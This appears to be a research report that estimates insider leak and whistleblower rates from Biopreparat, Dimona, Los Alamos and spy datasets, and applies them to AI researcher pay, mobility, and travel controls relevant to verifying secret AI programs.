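Biopreparat, founded in 1973 or 1974 depending on the source, relied heavily on cover stories, which Soviet officials called legends. Local officials who asked what an institute did would hear that it was working on medicines or, if they already knew too much, on secret defenses against germ warfare. The second story was partly true of other Soviet institutes, which made it more believable. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, writes that because of these stories, most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work.

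This makes the earlier estimate of 4,500 to 9,000 informed insiders look high. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, only about 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance for the offensive program. If that share held throughout Biopreparat, about 230 of its 32,000 employees were cleared. People without clearance could still guess. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, thought only a child could have failed to see what the work was for. The number of informed insiders was probably between a few hundred and several thousand.

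Outsiders had suspected for decades that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. In 1938 the Soviet defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that his country was fully prepared to use gas and bacteriological weapons if its enemies did so first. During the Second World War, German intelligence questioned Soviet prisoners who had worked at military facilities, and in 1945 American forces captured two of the officers who had collected this information. Much of it was useful, but some was badly wrong, including a report that placed an institute near Moscow when it was really about 750 kilometers away. All of it described a program that existed long before Biopreparat.

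The strongest warning about the Soviet biological weapons program came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West within months, partly through a Russian émigré magazine, and the United States asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, and the dispute continued until Russia acknowledged the military cause in 1992. Alibek told Congress that the plant had been making and storing scores of tons of anthrax weapon material a year.

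The Sverdlovsk accident gave Western governments good reason to suspect a violation, but it did not reveal the program's size. The plant belonged to the military, so the accident did not expose Biopreparat's civilian institutes. Denial also remained possible. As late as 1998, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had headed the military side of the program, told a newspaper that his computer analysis pointed to sabotage intended to discredit the institute.

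### Pasechnik, Alibek and the chance to leave

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad and was one of the few insiders whose job took him to the West. In October 1989, while in France to deal with a laboratory equipment supplier, he went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England within hours. He spent several years answering questions. The public first learned his name in 1994.

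His account gave Britain and the United States evidence of a large network of institutes behind a civilian front, some of them using genetic engineering to make germs more resistant to treatment. The two governments had previously thought they were dealing with a limited military effort. In May 1990 they protested to Moscow in private, because they wanted to settle the matter without a public quarrel, and the program remained secret from almost everyone else.

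Soviet leaders kept lying even then. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, took a draft reply to the foreign ministry, where a deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. American and British inspectors visited several sites in 1991, and Alibek admits the Soviets hid as much evidence as they could.

Alibek made his own trip abroad in December 1991 with a Soviet delegation that inspected former American biological weapons sites. The KGB had told Soviet scientists for years that the United States was running a secret program of its own. Alibek later said he found no sign of one and lost his main justification for the work. He left Biopreparat early in 1992 and defected to the United States that fall with his family. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the controls that had kept people like him from leaving were collapsing.

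Foreign travel gave Pasechnik the chance to defect and was part of the reason Alibek wanted to. The travel ban probably stopped many junior scientists from leaving, but the state had to exempt the people who knew the most, the directors who bought foreign equipment or negotiated with foreign officials.

Alibek could confirm Pasechnik's account from a higher position, since he had helped to run some 40 facilities and knew how they fitted together, while Pasechnik had run one institute. He described a plan to move the official Soviet smallpox collection to Vector, so that legitimate research on the virus would hide weapons work. But neither man had run the military institutes. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the defense ministry had yet spoken truthfully about the military side of the program, and that Russian law still punished people who revealed details of old secret programs.

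### Two whistleblowers

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, spent more than 25 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. His job included making sure that foreign intelligence could not detect traces of its work. He learned that the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, and that the work was continuing while the government negotiated a treaty to ban such weapons. He published an article in 1991 that attracted little attention, and lost his job soon afterwards. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a second article in the newspaper *Moscow News*. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov that October and tried him for revealing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994.

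Mirzayanov exposed the program but did not publish the formulas until 2008. He did it from inside Russia, at a time when a newspaper could print such an article and public pressure could help free him. Ten years earlier, probably no Soviet editor would have published it.

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, the center of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons program. He was one of about 150 people, out of the site's 2,700 employees, with access to an underground plant that separated plutonium. He secretly took dozens of photographs there before he lost his job in 1985, and he carried them abroad. The *Sunday Times* of London published his story in October 1986. Experts who studied his evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Before the story was published, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and kidnapped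 him. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

Vanunu went to the press only after losing his job, and Mirzayanov published his second article, which led to his arrest, after he was dismissed. By then neither man had a salary left to protect. Vanunu was also abroad, though that did not put him beyond Israel's reach. His photographs mattered as much as his testimony because they allowed experts to check his story.

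### Access mattered more than size

Biopreparat stayed hidden from Western governments for about 15 years, despite having some 32,000 employees. At Dimona, one of the 150 people with access exposed a much smaller operation. The table gives rough leak rates for the programs, using a period of about 20 years for Dimona's underground plant.

| Program | People counted | Years | Known disclosers | Rate per person per year |
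|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 1,500–3,000 | 2.5 | 4 | 5–11 in 10,000 |
| Biopreparat, earlier estimate of insiders | 4,500–9,000 | 15 | 1 | 7–15 in a million |
| Biopreparat, cleared staff only | About 230 | 15 | 1 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Dimona's underground plant | About 150 | 20 | 1 | 3 in 10,000 |

Three of these rates are each based on one person, so their similarity may be a coincidence. Still, the two Biopreparat rows show how much the rate depends on who counts as an insider. Counting insiders broadly gives a rate close to Grimes's, while counting them narrowly gives one close to the Los Alamos rate.

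If the wide count is more accurate, Soviet biologists were dozens of times less likely to disclose secrets than the staff of Los Alamos, and program size would explain little of the difference. The atomic spies believed in a foreign government and could meet its couriers in a nearby town. Most of Biopreparat's scientists had heard that they were defending their country against an American program, and they could not easily have met a foreigner even if they had doubted it. An AI program whose staff travel freely and have friends at foreign laboratories would be closer to Los Alamos in its staff's opportunities to leak.

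All these rates leave out people who disclosed secrets and were never found. Scientists in Biopreparat may have reported to Western intelligence for years without ever being publicly named. The public knew of two spies at Los Alamos until 1995, when the release of the Venona cables added Hall as a third. Seborer became the fourth in 2019. These additions doubled the estimated leak rate within 25 years, and one source of Soviet information on plutonium is still unidentified.

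## What datasets of spies and whistleblowers show

Several datasets of spies and whistleblowers cover many more cases than the histories of weapons programs do. They describe why people disclosed secrets and what happened to those people afterwards. But nearly all leave out colleagues who knew the same things and stayed silent, so they seldom show how likely an insider is to talk.

### Thirty whistleblowers

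Ethan Beri of Oxford University compiled the dataset for *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, supervised by Mauricio Baker of RAND. He drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. A fifth are from intelligence, the most common industry. Beri usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. He then filled in 58 fields about the person, the organization, the wrongdoing, the disclosure and the motives.

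Many of the results are ranges because Beri left fields blank rather than guess. Fear of retaliation, for example, was a deterrent in 13 cases, absent in 5, and unclear from the sources in the other 12. The true share in the sample is therefore between 43 percent (13 of 30) and 83 percent (25 of 30).

| Finding | Definite cases out of 30 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Feared retaliation | 13 | 43–83% |
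| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 40–83% |
| Faced social pressure against reporting | 14 | 47–77% |
| Sought anonymity | 4 | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 13 | 43–57% |
| Had a moral motive | 26 | 87–100% |
| Had a grudge | 10 | 33–63% |
| Had a financial motive | 8 | 27% |

These ranges account only for missing information, and chance adds more uncertainty because the sample is small. Even if exactly 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the retaliation rate among whistleblowers of this kind would run from about 39 to 73 percent.

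Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83 percent had gone to an outsider by their last report. At least 77 percent spoke up while still employed, unlike Vanunu, who went to the press after losing his job. If AI staff behaved the same way, managers would often hear a complaint before any outsider did, and could then fix the problem or move the person away from it.

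Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because the dataset consists of famous cases and a named whistleblower makes a better news story. Beri also suspects that many were too distressed to plan carefully. Two of the four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified.

The sample also contains only people whose disclosures eventually succeeded. Beri gathered some information on colleagues who kept quiet, but found it too sparse and imprecise to release. The median organization had about 38,000 employees, so the cases provide little evidence about groups of a few hundred. At least two thirds of the cases involved organizations that had already had a whistleblower. Shared grievances may explain this clustering, but large organizations also have more people who might speak up.

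Whistleblowers may also be slow to stop a violation. In the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of three years, longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Beri recommends that an AI whistleblower office pay informants a share of the penalty, possibly more than the 10 to 30 percent that US financial regulators offer. His reasons are that AI employees may be giving up lucrative careers and that reporting a colleague is socially harder in a tight-knit industry like theirs. He also wants a ban on retaliation, witness protection for people who are threatened, anonymous reporting, visas for foreign whistleblowers and enough staff to sort good tips from bad ones.

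The advice on protection follows fairly directly from the 30 cases, but the advice on rewards depends more on economic theory and experiments by other researchers. This is because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

### What moved American spies

The US Defense Department's personnel security research center has kept a database of American spies for decades. Herbig (2017) used it to analyze 209 people in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. Most had faced prosecution, but she also included people who defected, died or received immunity if there was clear evidence against them. She sorted them by the year they began spying.

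| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money was the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wish to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Naturalized citizens | 21% | 16% | 34% |
| Foreign business or professional contacts | 18% | 19% | 58% |
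| Began spying outside the United States | 41% | 22% | 18% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. The category includes communists and supporters of terrorist groups, so the figures do not separate ideology from attachment to a homeland.

Money was most important as a motive in the 1980s, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets. Investigators stopped 39 percent of that decade's group before they passed anything on.

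The motive rows in the table count only each person's strongest motive. When all motives are counted, money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people who began after 1989 (55 percent), divided loyalties for 45 percent, and grievance for 30 percent. Many people had several motives, and the 28 percent for money in Herbig's summary is its share of all 134 motives she recorded for the group.

The rise in divided loyalties could partly reflect a change in whom the government prosecuted. Classic espionage, passing defense secrets to a foreign government, fell from 95 percent of the 1980s group to 78 percent of the latest one. The rest included leaks to the press, export violations and work as an unregistered foreign agent.

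An earlier edition of the research suggests that this is not the main explanation. According to The Washington Times (2008), that edition found that ideology or foreign allegiance was the main motive for 17 of the 37 known spies since 1990, and money for only 10. The government had prosecuted fewer of the newer kinds of case by then, yet the share with divided loyalties was already higher than in the 2017 edition. In the later edition, money was slightly more common, with 25 people moved mainly by money and 24 by divided loyalties. Loyalty has therefore probably become more important since the Cold War, but it is unclear whether it has overtaken money.

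### Money as a temptation and as a reward

Few of the spies earned much. Of the 50 spies since 1990 whose payments are known, 34 received nothing and none received a million dollars. About half of the unpaid spies in the whole database were caught before delivering anything, and another quarter acted from conviction and did not ask for money. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who later worked for the US Pacific Command, received $800 to $1,500 for each paper he wrote for a Chinese contact. Payments this small would give a highly paid engineer little reason to take such a risk.

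But high pay may not remove the motive entirely. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began spying for Moscow because he wanted $50,000 to pay his debts. He later said the money had mattered because it showed he was not a failure. Someone whose salary covers their debts can still feel like a failure next to richer colleagues.

Money can also encourage people to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to see who exposed them. Employees exposed 19 percent, more than industry regulators (16 percent), auditors (14 percent) or the media (14 percent). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, exposed only 6 percent. A later version put the employees' share at 17 percent of 216 cases, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

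American law offers people who expose fraud against the government a share of the recovered money. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards affected who detected fraud without increasing the number of frivolous lawsuits. In a later summary, they conclude that money helps explain why employees come forward, and that hope of a better reputation is generally a weak incentive, except for journalists in large cases.

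This doesn't necessarily contradict Beri's data, in which nearly everyone had a moral motive and only eight people had a financial one, because the two studies measured different things. Dyck and colleagues asked whether the chance of a reward affected detection, while Beri judged people's reasons from published accounts of cases that mostly offered no reward. Someone can object on principle and still need money before risking a career. Beri cites a study of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who could claim 15 to 25 percent of any money recovered but still gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

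The SEC runs the best-known reward program. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalty when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). From 2011 to September 2024 it awarded over $2.2 billion to 444 people (National Law Review, 2024). The average is about $5 million, but a few very large awards pull it up, such as the roughly $98 million that two people shared in 2024.

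Most people who send the SEC a tip get no money. The SEC received about 26,000 tips in fiscal year 2026 and paid 65 people, or one for every 400 tips, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Tips had risen from 18,000 in 2023, even though annual payments fell from about $600 million to $158 million. People don't seem to react quickly to changes in annual payments, perhaps because they remember the largest awards.

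Scher proposes the SEC program as a model for rewarding people who report secret AI projects. The SEC can fund rewards by fining the companies it regulates, but a fine would be hard to collect from a state hiding an AI program, so the other parties to an agreement would probably have to pay the reward themselves. The reward would have to be large enough to make up for the future pay an insider would lose, which is a main reason to stay silent in the earlier model of an insider's choice.

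Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, which found that laws rewarding whistleblowers can deter companies from committing fraud. These laws can work even when nobody claims a reward, because a manager who knows that any subordinate could become rich by reporting a violation has a reason not to commit one. Rewards would deter a government less if it could imprison the subordinate.

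### Foreign ties and the chance to leave

Contacts abroad have become much more common among American spies. Since 1990, 58 percent have had foreign business or professional contacts, including 19 of the 44 born in the United States. Divided loyalties were a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalized citizens from this period and 13 of the 44 native-born spies.

However, spies with these ties did not have to travel or emigrate. The share who began spying outside the country fell by more than half, and some recent volunteers made contact over the internet. Only eight of the 209 defected before they could face trial, and all eight had begun spying before 1990. Most American spies were valuable because they had access to documents, so foreign governments had good reason to keep them in their jobs. An AI researcher's skills would remain useful after a move, so the espionage record is a poor guide to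 how many AI researchers might defect.

Recruiters can also exploit a person's hope of another job. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, wanted to retire from government and become a consultant. Tai-shen Kuo, a businessman passing information to a Chinese official, promised him a partnership in a defense company in Taiwan. Kuo also paid for Bergersen's gambling and let him believe that the secrets were going to Taiwan, when they were going to mainland China. An employee of an AI company who regularly receives genuine job offers might find such an approach hard to recognize.

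Some researchers share restricted work through ordinary academic contacts. John Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, put graduate students from China and Iran on an Air Force drone project despite warnings that this was illegal. He also emailed documents to colleagues in China and took other documents there to present. He received a four-year prison sentence.

Moving abroad can protect someone who has already disclosed secrets. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student in Washington. She then recruited Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. After Montes pleaded guilty in 2002, Velazquez resigned from her government job and moved to Sweden, where she was safe from extradition. The public did not learn of the case against her until 2013.

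Scher suggests that asylum should extend to a whistleblower's family, because a state could punish relatives who stayed behind. Beri's whistleblower data cannot show how much this would help, since nearly three quarters of the cases happened in the United States and few of the whistleblowers had to flee.

### The colleagues who stayed silent

To find out whether a trait makes people more likely to disclose secrets, a researcher has to know how common it is among everyone with access. If a is the share of disclosers with the trait and b is its share among all those with access, people with the trait are

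a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))

times as likely to disclose as people without it. Naturalized citizens make up 34 percent of the latest group of spies. If they were also 34 percent of the people with access, the ratio would be 1 and citizenship would make no difference. If they were only 10 percent, they would be about 4.6 times as likely to spy. Herbig does not give their share among people with access, so her figures do not show which is closer to the truth.

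She does roughly compare men with women. About four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets, while 91 percent of the latest spies were men. Men in such jobs were therefore about 2.5 times as likely as women to spy. This figure is approximate because 43 percent of these spies (29 people) had no security clearance when they began spying. Eleven of the 29 passed on unclassified information, which they could collect without such a job.

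None of the datasets allows the same calculation for high pay or for an offer from abroad. That would require a study matching each person who disclosed a secret with several colleagues of similar rank who knew the same secret and kept it.

An overall rate is also hard to calculate. At least 37 of the spies since 1990 held a clearance when they began. Suppose that an average of 3 million Americans held one over those 26 years. The rate would then be

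37 / (26 × 3,000,000) ≈ 0.5 in a million per year.

The rate for Los Alamos was at least a thousand times higher. Undiscovered spies account for some of the difference, but most people with clearances also know little that a foreign government would pay for. If only one in a hundred knew something valuable, and all 37 spies were among them, the rate in that group would be about 50 in a million. A program of 500 such people would then have about a 9 percent chance of at least one spy in four years, compared with 66 to 88 percent at the Los Alamos rate.

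## How well paid and how mobile AI researchers are

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). That is more than any of the recent spies in Herbig's study is known to have earned from espionage.

### What the companies pay

OpenAI's average stock compensation per employee is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. It is more than seven times what Google paid in 2003, the year before Google went public. OpenAI's stock compensation totaled 46 percent of its revenue, compared with about 6 percent at 18 other technology companies.

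The average is a poor guide to what a typical engineer earns, because it includes salespeople and office managers and a few very large grants can raise it. Researchers and engineers also receive high salaries and cash. CTech reports that OpenAI gave them one-time bonuses in August 2025, some worth several million dollars.

Meta made the largest known offers of 2025 while recruiting for a new AI laboratory. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Newspapers later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, and an offer to Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of a rival startup, that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed the account of Tulloch's offer. These figures come from a competitor and unnamed sources, and they concern only a handful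 of people.

### Pay still to come and money in the bank

Most of this pay is in shares, granted as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. Employees usually earn both in installments by staying, often over four years, which is called vesting. On a four-year schedule, an engineer with a $6 million grant who left after 21 months would keep about $2.6 million and lose about $3.4 million.

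Many companies make new employees wait before they receive their first installment of stock. OpenAI has ended its six-month wait, according to Particle News' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*, so a new employee can now leave after a few months and keep some stock.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Employees usually have to wait for a public listing or a tender offer, in which the company or its investors buy shares from them. Even after a listing, a lock-up agreement may limit how much they can sell at first.

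Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its planned listing, allows a rough split between pay still to be earned and wealth already earned. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on June 30, 2026, after subtracting the cost of exercising them. Vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of that, or 51 percent.

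That wealth is probably very unevenly spread. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least 82 percent of its staff had been there for 21 months or less. On a four-year vesting schedule, they could have earned at most 44 percent of their first grant. The options cost an average of $2.89 each to exercise, which suggests most went to people who joined when the company was worth far less.

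Newer employees have more to lose by leaving. The filing lists $23.7 billion in restricted stock expense that Anthropic has not yet recorded and expects to record over an average of about 2.1 years. About $2.9 billion of it appears to be for work already done. The rest comes to roughly $4 million per employee, which is a crude estimate of V, the future pay that an insider gives up by leaving or getting caught. The estimate excludes unvested options and any rise in the share price.

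Some of the wealth has already become cash. In April 2026, current and former Anthropic employees and other selected shareholders sold about $4.66 billion of the company's shares in a tender offer, at $25.91 each. After Anthropic's listing, eligible employees may sell up to 10 percent of their covered shares on the first day and another 35 percent once the company reports its 2026 results. Each of the seven founders plans to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, assuming a price of $74 a share, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

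Vested shares can still lose value, so someone who exposed a serious violation at the company might lose much of their savings unless they had already sold their shares.

Chinese companies also use shares to keep their researchers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has about 2,000 people in its AI division, Seed. In May 2026 it gave them shares tied to the value of its AI business rather than the whole company, according to 이's South Korean newspaper report, *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*. DeepSeek had trouble telling its researchers what their options were worth because it had never sold shares to outside investors. In June 2026 it raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation of about $51.8 billion, partly to improve pay. These figures don't include an average for Chinese staff that can be compared with OpenAI's.

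### What the weapons scientists received

Los Alamos generally tried to match what its scientists had earned at their universities, so few of them could have become rich there. They paid low rents for cramped housing on a muddy plateau. Senior staff lived on a street known as Bathtub Row, because its houses had the only bathtubs in town. Scientists joined for the physics, the famous colleagues and the war effort, and most expected to go home when the war ended.

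The Soviet Union relied more on material rewards. In January 1946, according to Holloway's history, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, that the state could surely let several thousand people live very well, with cars and country houses. After the first Soviet test in 1949, Kurchatov received a car, a country house, a large sum of money, the highest Soviet civilian honor and free travel within the country.

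These rewards were enormous by Soviet standards, but they had no value outside the country, so a physicist who defected would lose the house, the car and the status. An AI researcher who has sold shares can take the money almost anywhere.

### Where researchers come from and where they go

In 2019, 31 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had done their undergraduate degrees in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in Europe and India. The Paulson Institute, a US research organization, based these figures on a sample of 675 authors with papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

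Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed up on the 100 people in this sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities and 3 were in other countries.

About 1.7 percent a year moved to China. With a sample of only 100 people, sampling error alone means the true six-year share could be between about 5 and 18 percent. The sample also predates the current AI boom and is more academic than the staff of a frontier company. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are professors and 41 work for companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms. Their choices may be a poor guide to what a young engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

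Some of the ten who went to China are very capable. Two founded startups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors. In 2023, one of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K2.

Fewer Chinese researchers may now be coming to the United States. When the Paulson Institute repeated its study with authors from NeurIPS 2022, the share working at Chinese institutions had risen from 11 to 28 percent. But graduates of Chinese universities still made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organizations that year, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

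DeepSeek's staff have mostly stayed in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart examined the careers of the 223 researchers credited on the company's first five main papers. They found that 24 percent had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent only a year there. In June 2026 they published an update through Stanford's Hoover Institution, covering 356 researchers and seven papers.

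Johnston and Zegart could trace the affiliations of 271 of the 356 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on the careers of the other 85, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

This is consistent with the 10 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang found. They started with people who were working in the United States and checked who had left. Johnston and Zegart started with researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, most of whom work in China, so their sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed in America. It shows where DeepSeek found its staff, but not how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to return to China.

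The update also reports that how long people stayed in the United States did not predict whether they returned. But only 13 people had stayed five years or more, which is too few to settle the question.

### Changing employers

Researchers move between companies far more often than between countries. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits and 67 percent of OpenAI's were still at the company two years after joining. If people left at a steady rate, about 11 percent would leave Anthropic each year and 18 percent would leave OpenAI. These rates are roughly six to ten times the rate at which the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied moved to China, although the groups are different.

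Chinese companies also recruit from one another. Guo Daya, a central researcher on DeepSeek's R1 model, reportedly moved to ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, who had worked on DeepSeek's early language models, reportedly went to Tencent. But the 31 people at the center of DeepSeek's research appear on all seven papers in the Hoover study, so the company has kept at least a stable core.

The law affects how quickly researchers can change employers. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids these clauses in almost all employment contracts, so a researcher there can join a competitor immediately after resigning. British law allows them if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used clauses lasting up to a year. Chinese law allows up to two years for senior staff and others who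 know confidential information, as long as the employer pays them during that time.

A long non-compete protects a company's methods because knowledge in this field goes out of date quickly. But it doesn't prevent whistleblowing, and an employee kept out of work for a year may have the time and a reason to talk.

### Chinese travel limits in press reports

Most of the information about travel limits on particular groups of AI staff in China comes from Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, which cite unnamed people. The reports describe a steady tightening since early 2025. Early that year, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province warned AI leaders against visiting the United States, though there was no formal ban, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials feared that experts might reveal technical information or that the Americans might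 detain them as bargaining chips.

Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May 2026, people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, a step beyond the earlier warnings. According to Tom's Hardware, a previous directive had only required some engineers to report their travel plans. Officials reportedly decide who needs approval based on importance to China's AI ambitions, as well as employer and rank.

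Some senior researchers have also had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Without their passports, they cannot decide at short notice to attend a conference abroad, or to stay abroad after one.

In late September 2026, China extended its travel limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a reprinted Bloomberg report. Officials had told several people about the change, but it was unclear whether it applied to everyone under the earlier limits. These rules would make it much harder to defect with family, as Alibek did.

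The reports are consistent and specific enough that some form of control very likely exists. They don't include the number of people on the list or how often officials refuse a trip. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment.

The best-known individual case involves Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta bought it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. Despite the move to Singapore, Chinese authorities reportedly called its chief executive and chief scientist to Beijing for questioning in March 2026 and stopped them from leaving the country. The following month the Chinese government ordered both sides to undo the sale.

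### Chinese rules in force

The published law is narrower than the reported practice. State Council Order No. 841, in force since September 15, 2026, allows the commerce ministry and other national authorities to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving China if the person has broken rules such as those on technology exports and may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives time limits of six months to three years for some other exit bans but none for this one.

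Song and Guan (2026) write in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a Chinese law firm's commentary, that a ban requires a violation, and that a person's occupation or employer is not enough. They add that the order creates no new system for approving travel in advance, so it cannot by itself explain the approvals that Bloomberg describes. Authorities must normally give written reasons and explain how to appeal, but they can skip this if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

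How much protection this offers depends on how officials interpret the order. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says the offenses can be vaguely defined, and outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

A draft that China published in October 2026 could expose many more AI researchers to such a ban. It would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, it would cover the weights and source code of some of the largest and best-performing models, but not open-source technology. The draft was open for comment for a month. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register exports of the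 listed technologies. If the list becomes law, an engineer who shares a covered model abroad without permission could face an exit ban.

### American rules

The United States mostly restricts who can enter and what they can see. Sheehan and Zhuang write that restrictions and proposed bans since 2018 have left many Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees and stay to work. In September 2025, a presidential proclamation set a $100,000 fee for many new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee was initially set to last a year.

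Visas also make some employees less free than their colleagues. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses a job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An engineer on this visa who reports a violation therefore risks having to leave the country as well as losing a salary.

American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. However, most AI staff in the United States don't need travel approvals like those reported in China. They can take a holiday in Shanghai or a job in London without asking the government, as long as they don't take protected information with them.

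### Turning an open staff into a secret one

A government that wanted such a workforce to do classified work would have to start with citizenship. American rules limit access to classified information to US citizens, with rare and narrow exceptions. The Manhattan Project was more flexible. Enrico Fermi led the construction of the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and became a citizen only in 1944. Today's rule would probably exclude a large share of an AI company's researchers. The exact share is unknown because the origin data are based on where researchers studied, and many who studied abroad have since become US citizens.

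AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that standard background checks can take months or even years. Investigators examine criminal and financial records, and may interview friends and relatives or use a lie detector. According to the article, it is doubtful that they could clear a large fraction of the people such a project would want, because nearly half of top researchers are originally from China. That figure is worldwide. The 38 percent figure for American organizations is a better guide, but investigators would still have to ask about many relatives in China.

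A government could afford to match OpenAI's stock awards in a secret AI program. Matching the average award for 470 people, the number on the GPT-5 list, would cost about $705 million a year. Most US civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000 a year in salary, but a contractor could pay more, much as universities and companies employed most of the Manhattan Project's staff. The government would have to pay in cash, because a program whose existence is secret cannot list its shares. It would also have to explain how 470 people with no visible employer had become rich.

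Staff would have to stop publishing, or publish only harmless work. If DeepSeek's researchers suddenly stopped, outsiders would easily notice, because the 31 people named on all seven papers are publicly known. A careful program might therefore have them keep publishing on less important subjects. American companies already publish fewer technical details than DeepSeek, so their researchers' silence would attract less attention.

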